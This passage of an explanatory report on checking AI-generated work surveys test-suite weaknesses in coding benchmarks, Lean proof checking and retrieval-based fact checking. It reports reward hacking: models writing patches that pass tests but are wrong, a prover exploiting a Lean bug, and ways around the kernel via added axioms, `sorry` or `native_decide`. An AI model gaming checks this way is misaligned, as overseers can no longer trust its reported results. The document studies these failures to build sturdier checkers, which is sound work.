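As a control, the shuffled records contain the same actions in the same format, but each action is paired with the request from a different task. The zero in that row shows that the model needs records in which the action answers the request. It does not show that practice with the format is useless, because training on the shuffled records made the model worse. On new tasks from the system's own generator, the model trained on them passed 9 attempts, against 133 for the untrained model, apparently because it had learned to ignore the user's request.

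The Vim result depends heavily on the teacher. It supplied 80 percent of the section-by-section records and 92 percent of the outcome-first ones, and it passed 62.25 percent of attempts on the same examination, compared with 3.5 percent for its best student. When Schröder trained the small model only on 660 of its own verified attempts, it passed no examination attempts, but technical faults interrupted too many of those runs to support a conclusion. The experiment is therefore closer to copying a stronger model, with a check on what is copied, than to a model learning from its own experience. The student did better on 228 easier hand-written exercises, where one outcome-first adapter passed 41 percent of attempts and the untrained model 15 percent, though Schröder had not planned this as a test of learning.

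Schröder also repeated the Vim loop for three generations with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A fixed rule released a new adapter only if it beat the current one on new practice tasks and did not fall more than 5 points behind on older ones. This rule is a write gate for whole models, in addition to the gate for single records. It accepted five of the six new adapters, but the evidence cannot establish that the later ones were better, because the system recorded how many attempts passed but not which tasks they belonged to. The planned statistical test depends on whether eleven passes, for example, came from eleven tasks solved once each or three tasks solved several times.

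The examination was also too small to detect the gains expected from later adapters. These adapters scored 1.2 to 6.1 points higher than their predecessors on practice tasks. In the first generation, examination gains had been a tenth to a fifth of practice gains, so the later adapters would be expected to gain 0.1 to 1.3 points on the examination. An examination of 100 tasks can detect a difference of about 2.8 points at best, and Schröder estimates that detecting even the largest expected gain would require at least 720 tasks. It is therefore unclear whether learning continued after the first round or whether the model kept all its earlier skills.

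### Why a passing program can still be wrong

In Lua, the interpreter's output is the right answer by definition, but most programming tasks come with only a request and some tests. The following function simplifies a real case from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It prepares the settings for a database program, which expects the user's password under the name `PGPASSWORD`. The last line is the test.

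```python
def client_env(password):
    env = os.environ.copy()
    if password:
        env["PGPASSWORD"] = password
    return env

assert client_env("secret")["PGPASSWORD"] == "secret"
```

Yu and colleagues found 25 patches from leading coding agents that passed the original test but left out a step in the reference fix, which converts the password to text with `str(password)`. Without that step, if a configuration file stores the password as a number, such as 12345, the function puts a number where the operating system accepts only text, and the database program will not start.

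A test covers only a few of a practically unlimited number of inputs, and this one covered only a piece of text. Adding a test with 12345 would catch this mistake but could miss others. Tests also depend on how their writer understood the request. The issue asked for a new way of passing the password, and adding the 12345 test assumes that this includes passwords stored as numbers. Even the reference fix ignores a password stored as the number 0, because Python treats 0 as false in the `if` line. Whether that is a bug depends on what the users need, which can't be determined by running the code.

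### How often tests are wrong

Yu and colleagues measured how many wrong patches pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents, and ran them against stricter tests. Of these, 2,184 patches, or 19.78 percent, failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

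Yu and colleagues also had to correct some of the stricter tests. Inspecting them by hand, they found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details of the reference fix that a correct patch need not share. The 19.78 percent figure uses the corrected tests. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15 percent.

Training tasks have the same weakness. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 tasks from three public training sets, all of which had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. A language model wrote plausible wrong patches, and their system ran them through the real scoring program. On 5,351 tasks, or 30 percent, a wrong patch earned full reward. On another 1,233 tasks, the tests required behaviour the issue didn't mention, so a model could follow the request exactly and still fail.

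OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) focuses on correct solutions that tests reject. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced software engineers reviewing each one. Of the audited problems, 59.4 percent had material issues in the test design, the problem description, or both. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent, they checked for functions not mentioned in the description. One test imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed.

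The 59.4 percent applies to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full benchmark. The audit did not estimate how many of the other 362 problems have similar faults.

Wrong patches that passed their tests have also reached real training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the 5,016 recorded attempts used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, which its developers had kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan had a language model write short programs that ran each patch and the reference fix on the same inputs. When the results differed on a case that the issue described, other models reviewed whether the difference was a real mistake. The audit confirmed 324 wrong fixes, about 6.5 percent of the records. One removed the security checks from a login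 service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

Models rather than people labelled these cases, and they did not always agree. In the first batch of 873 patches, 169 gave a different answer from the reference on a case in the issue. One model judged 60 of these wrong and 91 harmless, for instance because only the order of the output differed, and left 18 undecided. The share of wrong patches in this batch was 6.4 to 10.5 percent, depending on which reviews are counted. In two other public training sets it was 5.4 and 2.3 percent. These figures are shares of the patches that passed, so they differ from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass.

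Rajan also measured how often a model could fool the tests when it tried to. When shown part of the reference fix, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the full fix on 22.4 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8 percent. Without that part of the fix, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 percent. Some of the differences may be harmless. If only differences on inputs stated in the issue are counted, the rates for models shown part of the fix fall to 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

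One-shot attacks on newer benchmarks worked on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Wrong passes were much rarer in ordinary use. Rajan's strict review confirmed 12 among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE. The tests' error rate therefore depends heavily on who writes the patches, and training that rewards passes can raise it, as with the learnable errors described earlier.

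### What training on weak tests does to a model

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such errors, following a plan registered before the data existed. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A companion project provides about 105 more tests per exercise. Zhang used RLVR to train two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

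After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the additional tests was 0.20 points better on 292 exercises that neither copy had trained on. The true difference was probably below 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points without a matching gain in ability.

Zhang then went through all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded but that failed the additional ones. About 48 percent contained real bugs, with a plausible range of 36 to 61 percent. Many of the others were acceptable programs that the additional tests wrongly rejected, or that failed on inputs the exercise did not allow. With two other small models, the shares containing real bugs were 45 and 63 percent. Training therefore rewarded real mistakes, even though the average harm was small.

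The untrained models already made these mistakes, and the share of false passes among rewarded programs barely rose during training, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter to 15.2 percent in the last. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. Correct programs also still passed more often than wrong ones on average, so the index *J* was positive.

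The experiment covers only small models and short exercises. Zhang doubled the training length for the two other models and found no increase in false passes, but for one of them the test could easily have missed a moderate increase. The gains were also small. Both copies improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the data cannot quite rule out, would be a considerable part of the gain from training.

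Work on longer tasks suggests that better tests do help. Liu and colleagues compared training sets for a 4-billion-parameter coding agent and report that strengthening the tests improved its results on new tasks, while its scores on the training tasks fell. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a positive correlation between a measure of test quality and the performance of models trained with those tests.

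A skill library does not compare attempts with each other as RLVR does, so it is more vulnerable to weak tests. If the password function above were added to the library, every later skill that called it would fail for users whose passwords are stored as numbers.

### Making the tests harder to fool

Mutation testing introduces deliberate mistakes into a correct program and checks whether the tests catch them. Each altered program is called a mutant, and an incorrect mutant that passes shows which test is missing. Yu and colleagues first used GPT-5 to write tests that run all the code affected by the reference fix. These tests caught at least one previously accepted patch in 198 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests aimed at mutants that still passed raised this to 251 tasks and increased the agents' average drop in score from 11.3 to 14.6 points. Mutants help because a test can run a faulty line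 without checking the part of the result that the fault changes. In the password example, the existing test runs every line of the function.

Tests written by a language model also need to be checked. In Rajan's experiments, 65 of 105 such tests, or 61.9 percent, failed on the reference fix. Asking a judge instead of running the tests was unreliable. Execution could check 61 of the judge's decisions that a new test would block a particular wrong fix, and 31 were right. Rajan therefore keeps a test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. Under this rule, 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the training data now have a test that catches them.

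Held-out tests, which training never uses, show when a model is getting better at passing the training tests without getting better at the work. They don't stop the model from learning a wrong program. In Schröder's Vim experiment, the model trained on section-by-section records passed 62.5 percent of attempts on new tasks from the system's own generator but only 1.8 percent on the hand-written examination. Held-out tests lose their value once models have seen them. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

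A large independent set of tests can also show which exercises most need their original tests repaired. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count predicted which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the false rewards.

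These methods all rely on a reference fix or a second set of tests, and a deployed model that has just fixed a user's bug usually has neither. It can write its own tests, but if it misunderstood the bug, it can write a test that passes on a wrong patch. Running the test on the code with and without the patch takes little compute and helps guard against this, since a test that passes both times gives no evidence that the patch works. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, built this comparison into a search over different places and ways to fix a bug. The search solved 52.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 46.8 percent for eight ordinary attempts, and took about half as many steps. The comparison accounts for only part of this gain, which comes from the whole procedure.

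Mohsin and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write tests that better distinguish correct patches from faulty ones. For each issue, the model wrote a patch and a test. The training system then made faulty variants of the patch and used the benchmark's tests, which the model never saw, to confirm that the variants were wrong. The model earned reward for a correct patch and for a test that caught the faulty variants, and lost some if its test accepted a wrong patch or rejected a right one.

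After training, the model solved 43.0 percent of 270 held-out issues at the first attempt, up from 35.2 percent. Training that rewarded only correct patches reached 39.6 percent, so the reward for better tests seems to have contributed some of the gain. Before training, the model's typical test contained no assertions and so checked nothing; afterwards it contained 11. On a fixed collection of patches, the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted fell from 27.0 to 12.6 percent, and the share of right patches they accepted rose from 72 to 80 percent.

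The improvement was smaller for mistakes unlike those in training. The trained model's tests rejected 91 percent of mutants of a familiar kind but only 74 percent of wrong patches that other models had produced naturally. *ExecCritic* (2026) also trained a model to write tests, and reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate by 22.6 points to 62.2 percent. Success meant distinguishing the original code from the reference fix, which is easier than distinguishing a good fix from a plausible bad one.

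In the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, only 41.7 percent of the patches that passed the tests after training were correct, up from 26.8 percent before it. The formula for learned falsehood gives about this result when a checker accepts 12.6 percent of incorrect patches and roughly one patch in ten is correct. If half the patches were correct, only about 14 percent of the patches the same checker accepted would be wrong. A model's own tests are therefore a more reasonable gate for work it usually gets right than for work at the limit of its ability, where most of the patches that pass may be wrong.

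## Proof checkers as the condition for learning mathematics

Tests try a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every case. If a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check each step mechanically. Most of the recent AI work on formal proofs uses the proof checker Lean. A write gate for mathematics requires only a proof of the theorem, but the Gödel machine required a proof that a change to its own code would be useful.

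### How Lean checks a proof

Consider the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean it takes two lines:

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof as data whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P (here `hp`) first and a proof of Q (`hq`) second. The proof on the second line is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that does the final checking, confirms that each piece has the type its place requires. If the second line ended in `⟨hp, hq⟩`, the kernel would reject the theorem because `hp` proves P where a proof of Q is required.

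People and models usually build this data with *tactics*, which are short commands, rather than writing it by hand. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) prove the same theorem with `intro P Q h; simp [h]` in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It doesn't matter if a tactic has bugs or the model that chose it is unreliable, as long as the kernel checks the finished proof.

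Trust therefore depends on the kernel and the axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns grouping objects into classes. The small theorem above needs none of them.

When a proof checker decides what a model may learn, a statement passes if someone finds a proof of it and fails if someone proves its negation. If a search finds neither, the statement gets no verdict, because it may still be true.

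### How AlphaProof learned from checked proofs

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, used this check in its training loop. Hubert and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter network trained on code and mathematical text. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples of the next tactic a human used in a proof, taken from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.

The loop needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each. The model first learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. When it produced a new translation of a problem that already had an expert version, AlphaProof tried to prove the two equivalent, and the translations it proved equivalent became training data.

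The translator was still often wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its single best attempt was right 60 percent of the time overall, 81.3 percent in algebra and 33.3 percent in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues kept the incorrect translations. A mistranslated problem is still a definite formal statement that the system can try to prove or disprove, so it works as practice.

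For each statement, the system chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, and a tree search used both to decide which partial proofs to extend. Lean ran every tactic. The system gave a larger search budget, up to a limit, to statements it failed to solve, and it gave priority to statements it solved only some of the time.

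The network was trained by expert iteration, with a proof kernel as the checker. Successful proofs and disproofs went into a store of training examples, and the network did not train on failed attempts. Each training batch took 90 percent of its examples from this store and 10 percent from Mathlib.

AlphaProof could also keep learning while it worked on a hard problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of the network then trained on these by the same loop while continuing to attempt the original. The table shows how much this improved results on problems the system had not trained on. The unit of computing is one of Google's AI chips running for the stated time.

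| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems (no geometry) | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants of each one. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the five problems into formal language by hand, and they failed to translate one of them on the first day.

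### What provers can do in 2026

In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a public service that proves 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, at an average cost of $0.17 each. The service runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight general model with no special training for proofs. The model writes Lean code, reads the errors and tries again.

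Eureka's weights stay fixed, but when a run fails, the next one starts from the partly finished file and the model's notes. Across eight benchmarks, Eureka proved 83.4 percent of the entries on first runs, and restarts raised this to 94.2 percent. On 24 recent competition problems, the number proved rose from 5 to 22. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare restarts with fresh attempts, so some of these gains may come simply from trying again.

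Other systems build larger bodies of checked mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a group of agents that formalized two research papers in Lean. The agents proved seven target theorems, covering four problems posed by Paul Erdős, in about 27,000 lines of code with 302 linked proof nodes.

AI systems have also produced checked proofs of previously unproved results. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument in January, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. In October, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) reported in *h1* that GPT-5.6 Sol had settled eight of 236 statements listed as open in a public collection of formal conjectures. The eight include one about how fast van der Waerden numbers grow and another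 about the existence of a highly entangled quantum state. The longest accepted proof across all their experiments had 7,124 lines, which a kernel can check without a human having to read them.

### When the formal statement says something else

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to the sentence that someone meant to express. Suppose a model proposes this claim: "If *n* is the smallest period of a sequence, then *n* divides every other period." The sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … has smallest period 3, and its other periods are 6, 9 and so on. The claim is true, but proving it takes a short argument about remainders. Here is a plausible translation with a proof that avoids the argument altogether:

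```lean
theorem smallest_period_divides (w : ℕ → ℕ) (n k : ℕ)
    (pos : 0 < n)
    (period : ∀ i, w (i + n) = w i)
    (smallest : ∀ m < n, ¬ ∀ i, w (i + m) = w i)
    (other : ∀ i, w (i + k) = w i) :
    n ∣ k :=
  (smallest 0 pos (fun i => rfl)).elim
```

The mistake is in the line named `smallest`, the assumption that no number *m* below *n* is a period. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps, because *w*(*i* + 0) is *w*(*i*). The assumption therefore implies that 0 is not a period, which is false for every sequence. The last line derives this contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

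The proof never uses *k*. If the conclusion were changed to "*n* is even", the same last line would still pass, although the sequence above has smallest period 3. A gate that stored the English sentence next to the Lean proof would then record a false statement as proved. Adding the condition 0 < *m* to the `smallest` line fixes the translation.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports this slip in an early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. A problem in another benchmark, FormalMath, has a similar error. It assumes that for every natural number *n*, the terms of a sequence indexed by the divisors of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. The original problem meant positive *n*. Lean gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at *n* = 0 the assumption says that 0 equals 1.

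Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over five widely used Lean benchmarks and produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about risky patterns, such as division without a guarantee that the denominator is nonzero. Only 398 come with a mechanical proof of an error, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Gupta and Joshi cite this audit as evidence that formal proofs do not escape checker errors.

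Neither number is an error rate, because the checks covered 13 released versions of the five benchmarks and the same faulty problem can count several times. About half of the proven findings come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, where the checker flagged 199 unsound axioms. FormalMath gives a better idea of ordinary translation faults, with 141 proven findings among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per hundred. That figure still leaves out any statement that is consistent and provable but doesn't match the original problem.

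Some of these faults come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, 2 / 0 is 0, and the real square root of −1 is 0. Others come from leaving out part of the problem. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but several Lean versions contain only the inequality, so a model can prove them without finding the equality cases.

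Mistranslation can also make a true claim impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A write gate would have held or rejected those results because of the faulty translation.

Provers expose some of these errors. Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces, because the translation lacked a hypothesis. Aristotle found an unexpectedly easy proof of Erdős Problem 124, which revealed that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. A gate could similarly try to derive a contradiction from a statement's assumptions before accepting any proof of it. This check would have caught the error in the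 period example, but not the missing half of the Olympiad problem.

Language models can compare the formal statement with the original, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the labelled faults, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses this kind of AI audit for research-level theorems, with instructions to look for subtle errors in both the definitions and the statement.

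Human experts can misjudge a translation too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the Lean translation of a linear algebra exercise as faulty because it omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they describe as essential. But the result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces, given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts. The translation is therefore true and more general than the textbook version.

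### Translating and proving as a training gate

Gupta and Joshi also point to a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and uses the proofs as rewards. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems without the answer key. A model attempts each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and this answer into a formal statement, check that the translation is consistent with the original, and search for a proof. If Lean verifies a proof, every attempt that gave this answer receives a reward.

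This pipeline accepted 88.0 percent of all right answers, and 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right. A language-model judge accepted more of the right answers, 96.1 percent, but only 75.9 percent of the answers it accepted were right. If both checked the same answers, the pipeline accepted about half as many wrong ones as the judge did.

So 15.5 percent of what passed was still wrong, even with a proof kernel as the final check. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, and the model might answer 24. If the translation into Lean says only that 24 is divisible by both, Lean will accept a proof, although the right answer is 12.

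A missing proof is hard to interpret, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may be bad or the search may have been too short. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of handling these cases. The table averages their results over the three models and nine benchmarks, which include coding and general knowledge as well as mathematics.

| What earned a reward in training | Average score |
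|---|---|
| No training | 27.1 |
| Most common answer, unchecked | 35.0 |
| Answers approved by a judge | 35.5 |
| Proved answers, otherwise the most common answer | 31.0 |
| Proved answers, otherwise nothing | 35.8 |
| Proved answers, otherwise the "ResZero" rule | 37.1 |
| Answers that match the answer key | 37.0 |

Under ResZero, the most common answer gets a small penalty when it has no proof, and the reward for each less common answer depends on how many other attempts share it. Models trained this way did as well as those trained on the answer key. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning still works when a fair number of verdicts are wrong.

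Most of the improvement in this comparison came from the rule for unproved answers rather than from the proofs themselves. Rewarding only proved answers, which is the closest equivalent of holding unproved candidates, beat the judge by just 0.3 points. Rewarding the most common answer when its proof had failed was worse than never checking.

### Getting around the kernel

A gate can also fail because the proof never reaches the kernel, or because someone has added axioms that the kernel accepts without proof. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's `apply?` tactic, combined with another error, could make Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, to this bug. They argue that a model trained this way will find any loophole that raises its reward.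 These proofs show that a model produced the exploit, but not that it learned to do so from training.

Adding axioms is a simpler way to get around the checker. If a file declares a claim as an axiom, any later proof can cite it as if it had been proved. Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, `sorry`, has much the same effect, because other code can use the unfinished theorem. In a library that a model keeps extending, one such entry could support many later theorems. Another tactic, `native_decide`, settles a claim by running compiled code, so the proof depends on the whole compiler being correct as well as the small kernel. Known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements.

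Careful systems therefore check the finished proof again, outside the environment in which the model worked. Hubert and colleagues ran each of AlphaProof's proofs through the standard Lean program and confirmed that it used only the three usual axioms. Eureka uses a separate tool called Comparator, which rebuilds the original file and the model's file in isolation and confirms that the theorem statements, and every definition they rely on, are unchanged. It then rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again.

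Checking the definitions matters because a model that could redefine "prime" could prove almost anything about primes. Running the proof again does not protect against a bug in the kernel, since the same kernel would repeat the mistake. A second, independently written kernel would be a better safeguard. None of the failures that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe was a mistake in the kernel.

### What passes and what stays out

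With those precautions, a proof checker is a very reliable test for formal theorems and lemmas. A system can add each one that passes to a library for use in later proofs. A mistranslated theorem does little harm in the library, because the formal statement is still true. It does harm when a model translates the entry back into ordinary language or learns the English version that came with it.

Proof checking also works well as a condition for learning how to prove things. Training made AlphaProof's weights better at predicting which tactic to try next, and bad translations could be almost as useful for this as good ones. However, the kernel checks only Eureka's final proof, not the notes Eureka carries from one run to the next, such as a note saying that some approach is hopeless.

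Lean can also express properties of programs, and Eureka proved the statements in 850 of 866 tasks of this kind. Someone still has to write down what the program should do. In ten further tasks, Eureka disproved the statement it was given, in one case because the statement lacked a condition that the theorem needed.

Lean does not yet have the definitions needed to state problems in some areas of mathematics. For this reason, another system handled Olympiad geometry instead of AlphaProof. On a benchmark about random processes, Eureka proved 111 of 114 statements that used existing definitions. Another 336 statements concerned objects that Mathlib does not define, so they included the properties they needed as assumptions. Eureka proved 243 of these statements, but the kernel does not check the assumptions, so the results hold only if the assumptions are correct.

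A proof also does not show that a result is worth learning. The kernel will accept 1 + 1 = 2 and any number of other correct sums. The Erdős problems matter to mathematicians because Erdős and others thought them worth asking. AlphaProof ranked its training problems by "interestingness", but a problem counted as interesting if the system had not yet tried it often, or had solved it on some attempts and failed on others. This is a useful measure of what to practise next. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste and the invention of new concepts as open problems.

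## Checking factual claims against retrieved sources

Most of what people tell an assistant can't be checked with tests or a proof checker. To check a claim that an office has moved, for example, a write gate has to search for a source that states or contradicts it. The verdict then depends on how the system words the claim, what the search returns, and how a language model interprets the results.

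### From one message to separate verdicts

Suppose a resident asks the city's assistant about the housing office and then writes: "They moved to Station Road in March, they open on Saturdays now, there's a ramp at the back, and it's much nicer." A checker might handle the message like this:

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The city's housing office moved to Station Road in March 2026. | A city notice gives the new address from 3 March | Supported |
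| The housing office on Station Road opens on Saturdays. | The office's current page lists all its hours, Monday to Friday | Contradicted |
| The housing office on Station Road has a ramp at the back. | Nothing about entrances | Undecided |
| The new office is much nicer than the old one. | No search, because this is an opinion | Dropped |

The gate would write the claim about the move, reject the one about Saturdays and hold the one about the ramp.

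Researchers developed this method to measure how accurate long answers are. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split model-written biographies into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each) and scored each biography by the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. It split sentences because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a step that rewrites vague references. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also used Google Search, but extracted only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute.

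Splitting a text into claims can produce trivial or overlapping ones. From one text, SAFE extracted "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two more claims that overlapped with these. Such claims pass easily and make a text look more reliable than it is. Splitting can also remove the link between facts. "The office moved because the old building flooded" might become two true claims, one about a move and one about a flood, and nobody would check whether the flood caused the move.

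Each claim must also make sense alone. FActScore could extract "His notable film credits include The Game", which is useless as a search query. VeriScore avoids this by also showing the extracting model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. Sometimes the context does not settle the meaning. If the resident had just mentioned both the housing office and a housing association, "they" could refer to either. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a system that identifies such ambiguous cases, and reports that 99 percent of the claims Claimify extracts follow from the original text. A wrong guess about "they" causes the same problem as a mistranslated theorem, because the search may find support for a claim the resident never made.

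Next, the system drops claims it cannot check. VeriScore keeps descriptions of a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and leaves out opinions, advice and personal experiences. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's filter mistakenly removed some claims that a search could have checked.

VeriScore uses the claim as the search query and reads the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. When people reviewed these results, the top one supported or contradicted the claim 35.6 percent of the time, and the last one 13.3 percent. An excerpt is often enough to check an address, but it is much less useful when the evidence is spread over a long document.

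### When no source mentions the claim

The ramp may well exist even though no web page mentions it. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true or false while the available evidence is too weak to settle it.

Many checkers don't distinguish claims that the sources contradict from claims that the sources merely fail to support. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, left some part of 128 unsettled, and conflicted with one another on 7. VeriScore labels all of the last three groups "unsupported". This is defensible for grading an answer, since a model should be able to back up what it writes. But a gate that treated "unsupported" as "false" would reject 144 of these claims, although the search had clearly contradicted only 9.

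The true claims lost this way are mostly obscure ones. Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because his Wikipedia page did not mention it. They also rejected the correct claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, a fact that appears on the page about *Românul* but not on Arbore's. A model whose gate rejected such claims would learn mostly about people and places that are already well documented.

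*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks it, gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that is incompatible with it, such as a different founding date. If the evidence does not mention the subject, the verdict is always "insufficient". Without these rules, a judge treats a lack of evidence as a contradiction and marks too many claims as false.

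When a source is complete, a claim's absence from it is evidence against the claim. The prompts in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allow a model to answer "no" from absence only if the evidence covers the exact scope of the question. For example, if a full list of an office's current opening hours omits Saturday, that is good evidence that the office is closed that day. Last year's list would not meet the condition, and neither would a news story about the office's move.

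An undecided verdict can also mean that the search failed. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counts "not enough information" as the right response whenever the search misses the article that matches the claim. A claim can therefore be true and well documented but still undecided, so a gate that holds back such a claim should repeat the search later.

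Checkers have been poor at recognising when evidence is insufficient or conflicting. AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, has a separate label for each case. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either label. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a verdict earned credit only if the system's evidence was also good enough, so bad searches may explain some of the low scores. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also cites work in which small models abstained even when they had enough evidence, while large models answered without enough.

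Newer systems can at least report the categories separately. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon used Google Search to check 5,477 factual claims from explanations that AI models had written. It labelled 5,192 supported, 161 contradicted, 61 insufficiently evidenced and 63 impossible to assess. Evidence was insufficient for only about 1 percent, probably because models tend to mention well-documented facts. The same check would leave many more claims undecided in residents' reports about ramps and queues. Argon had also written some of the explanations, so the check was not fully independent.

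### When a judge overrides its source

A good source does not help if the model acting as judge relies on its prior knowledge instead. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen language models graded answers to questions against a reference answer. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong one but kept the instruction to grade only by agreement with the reference.

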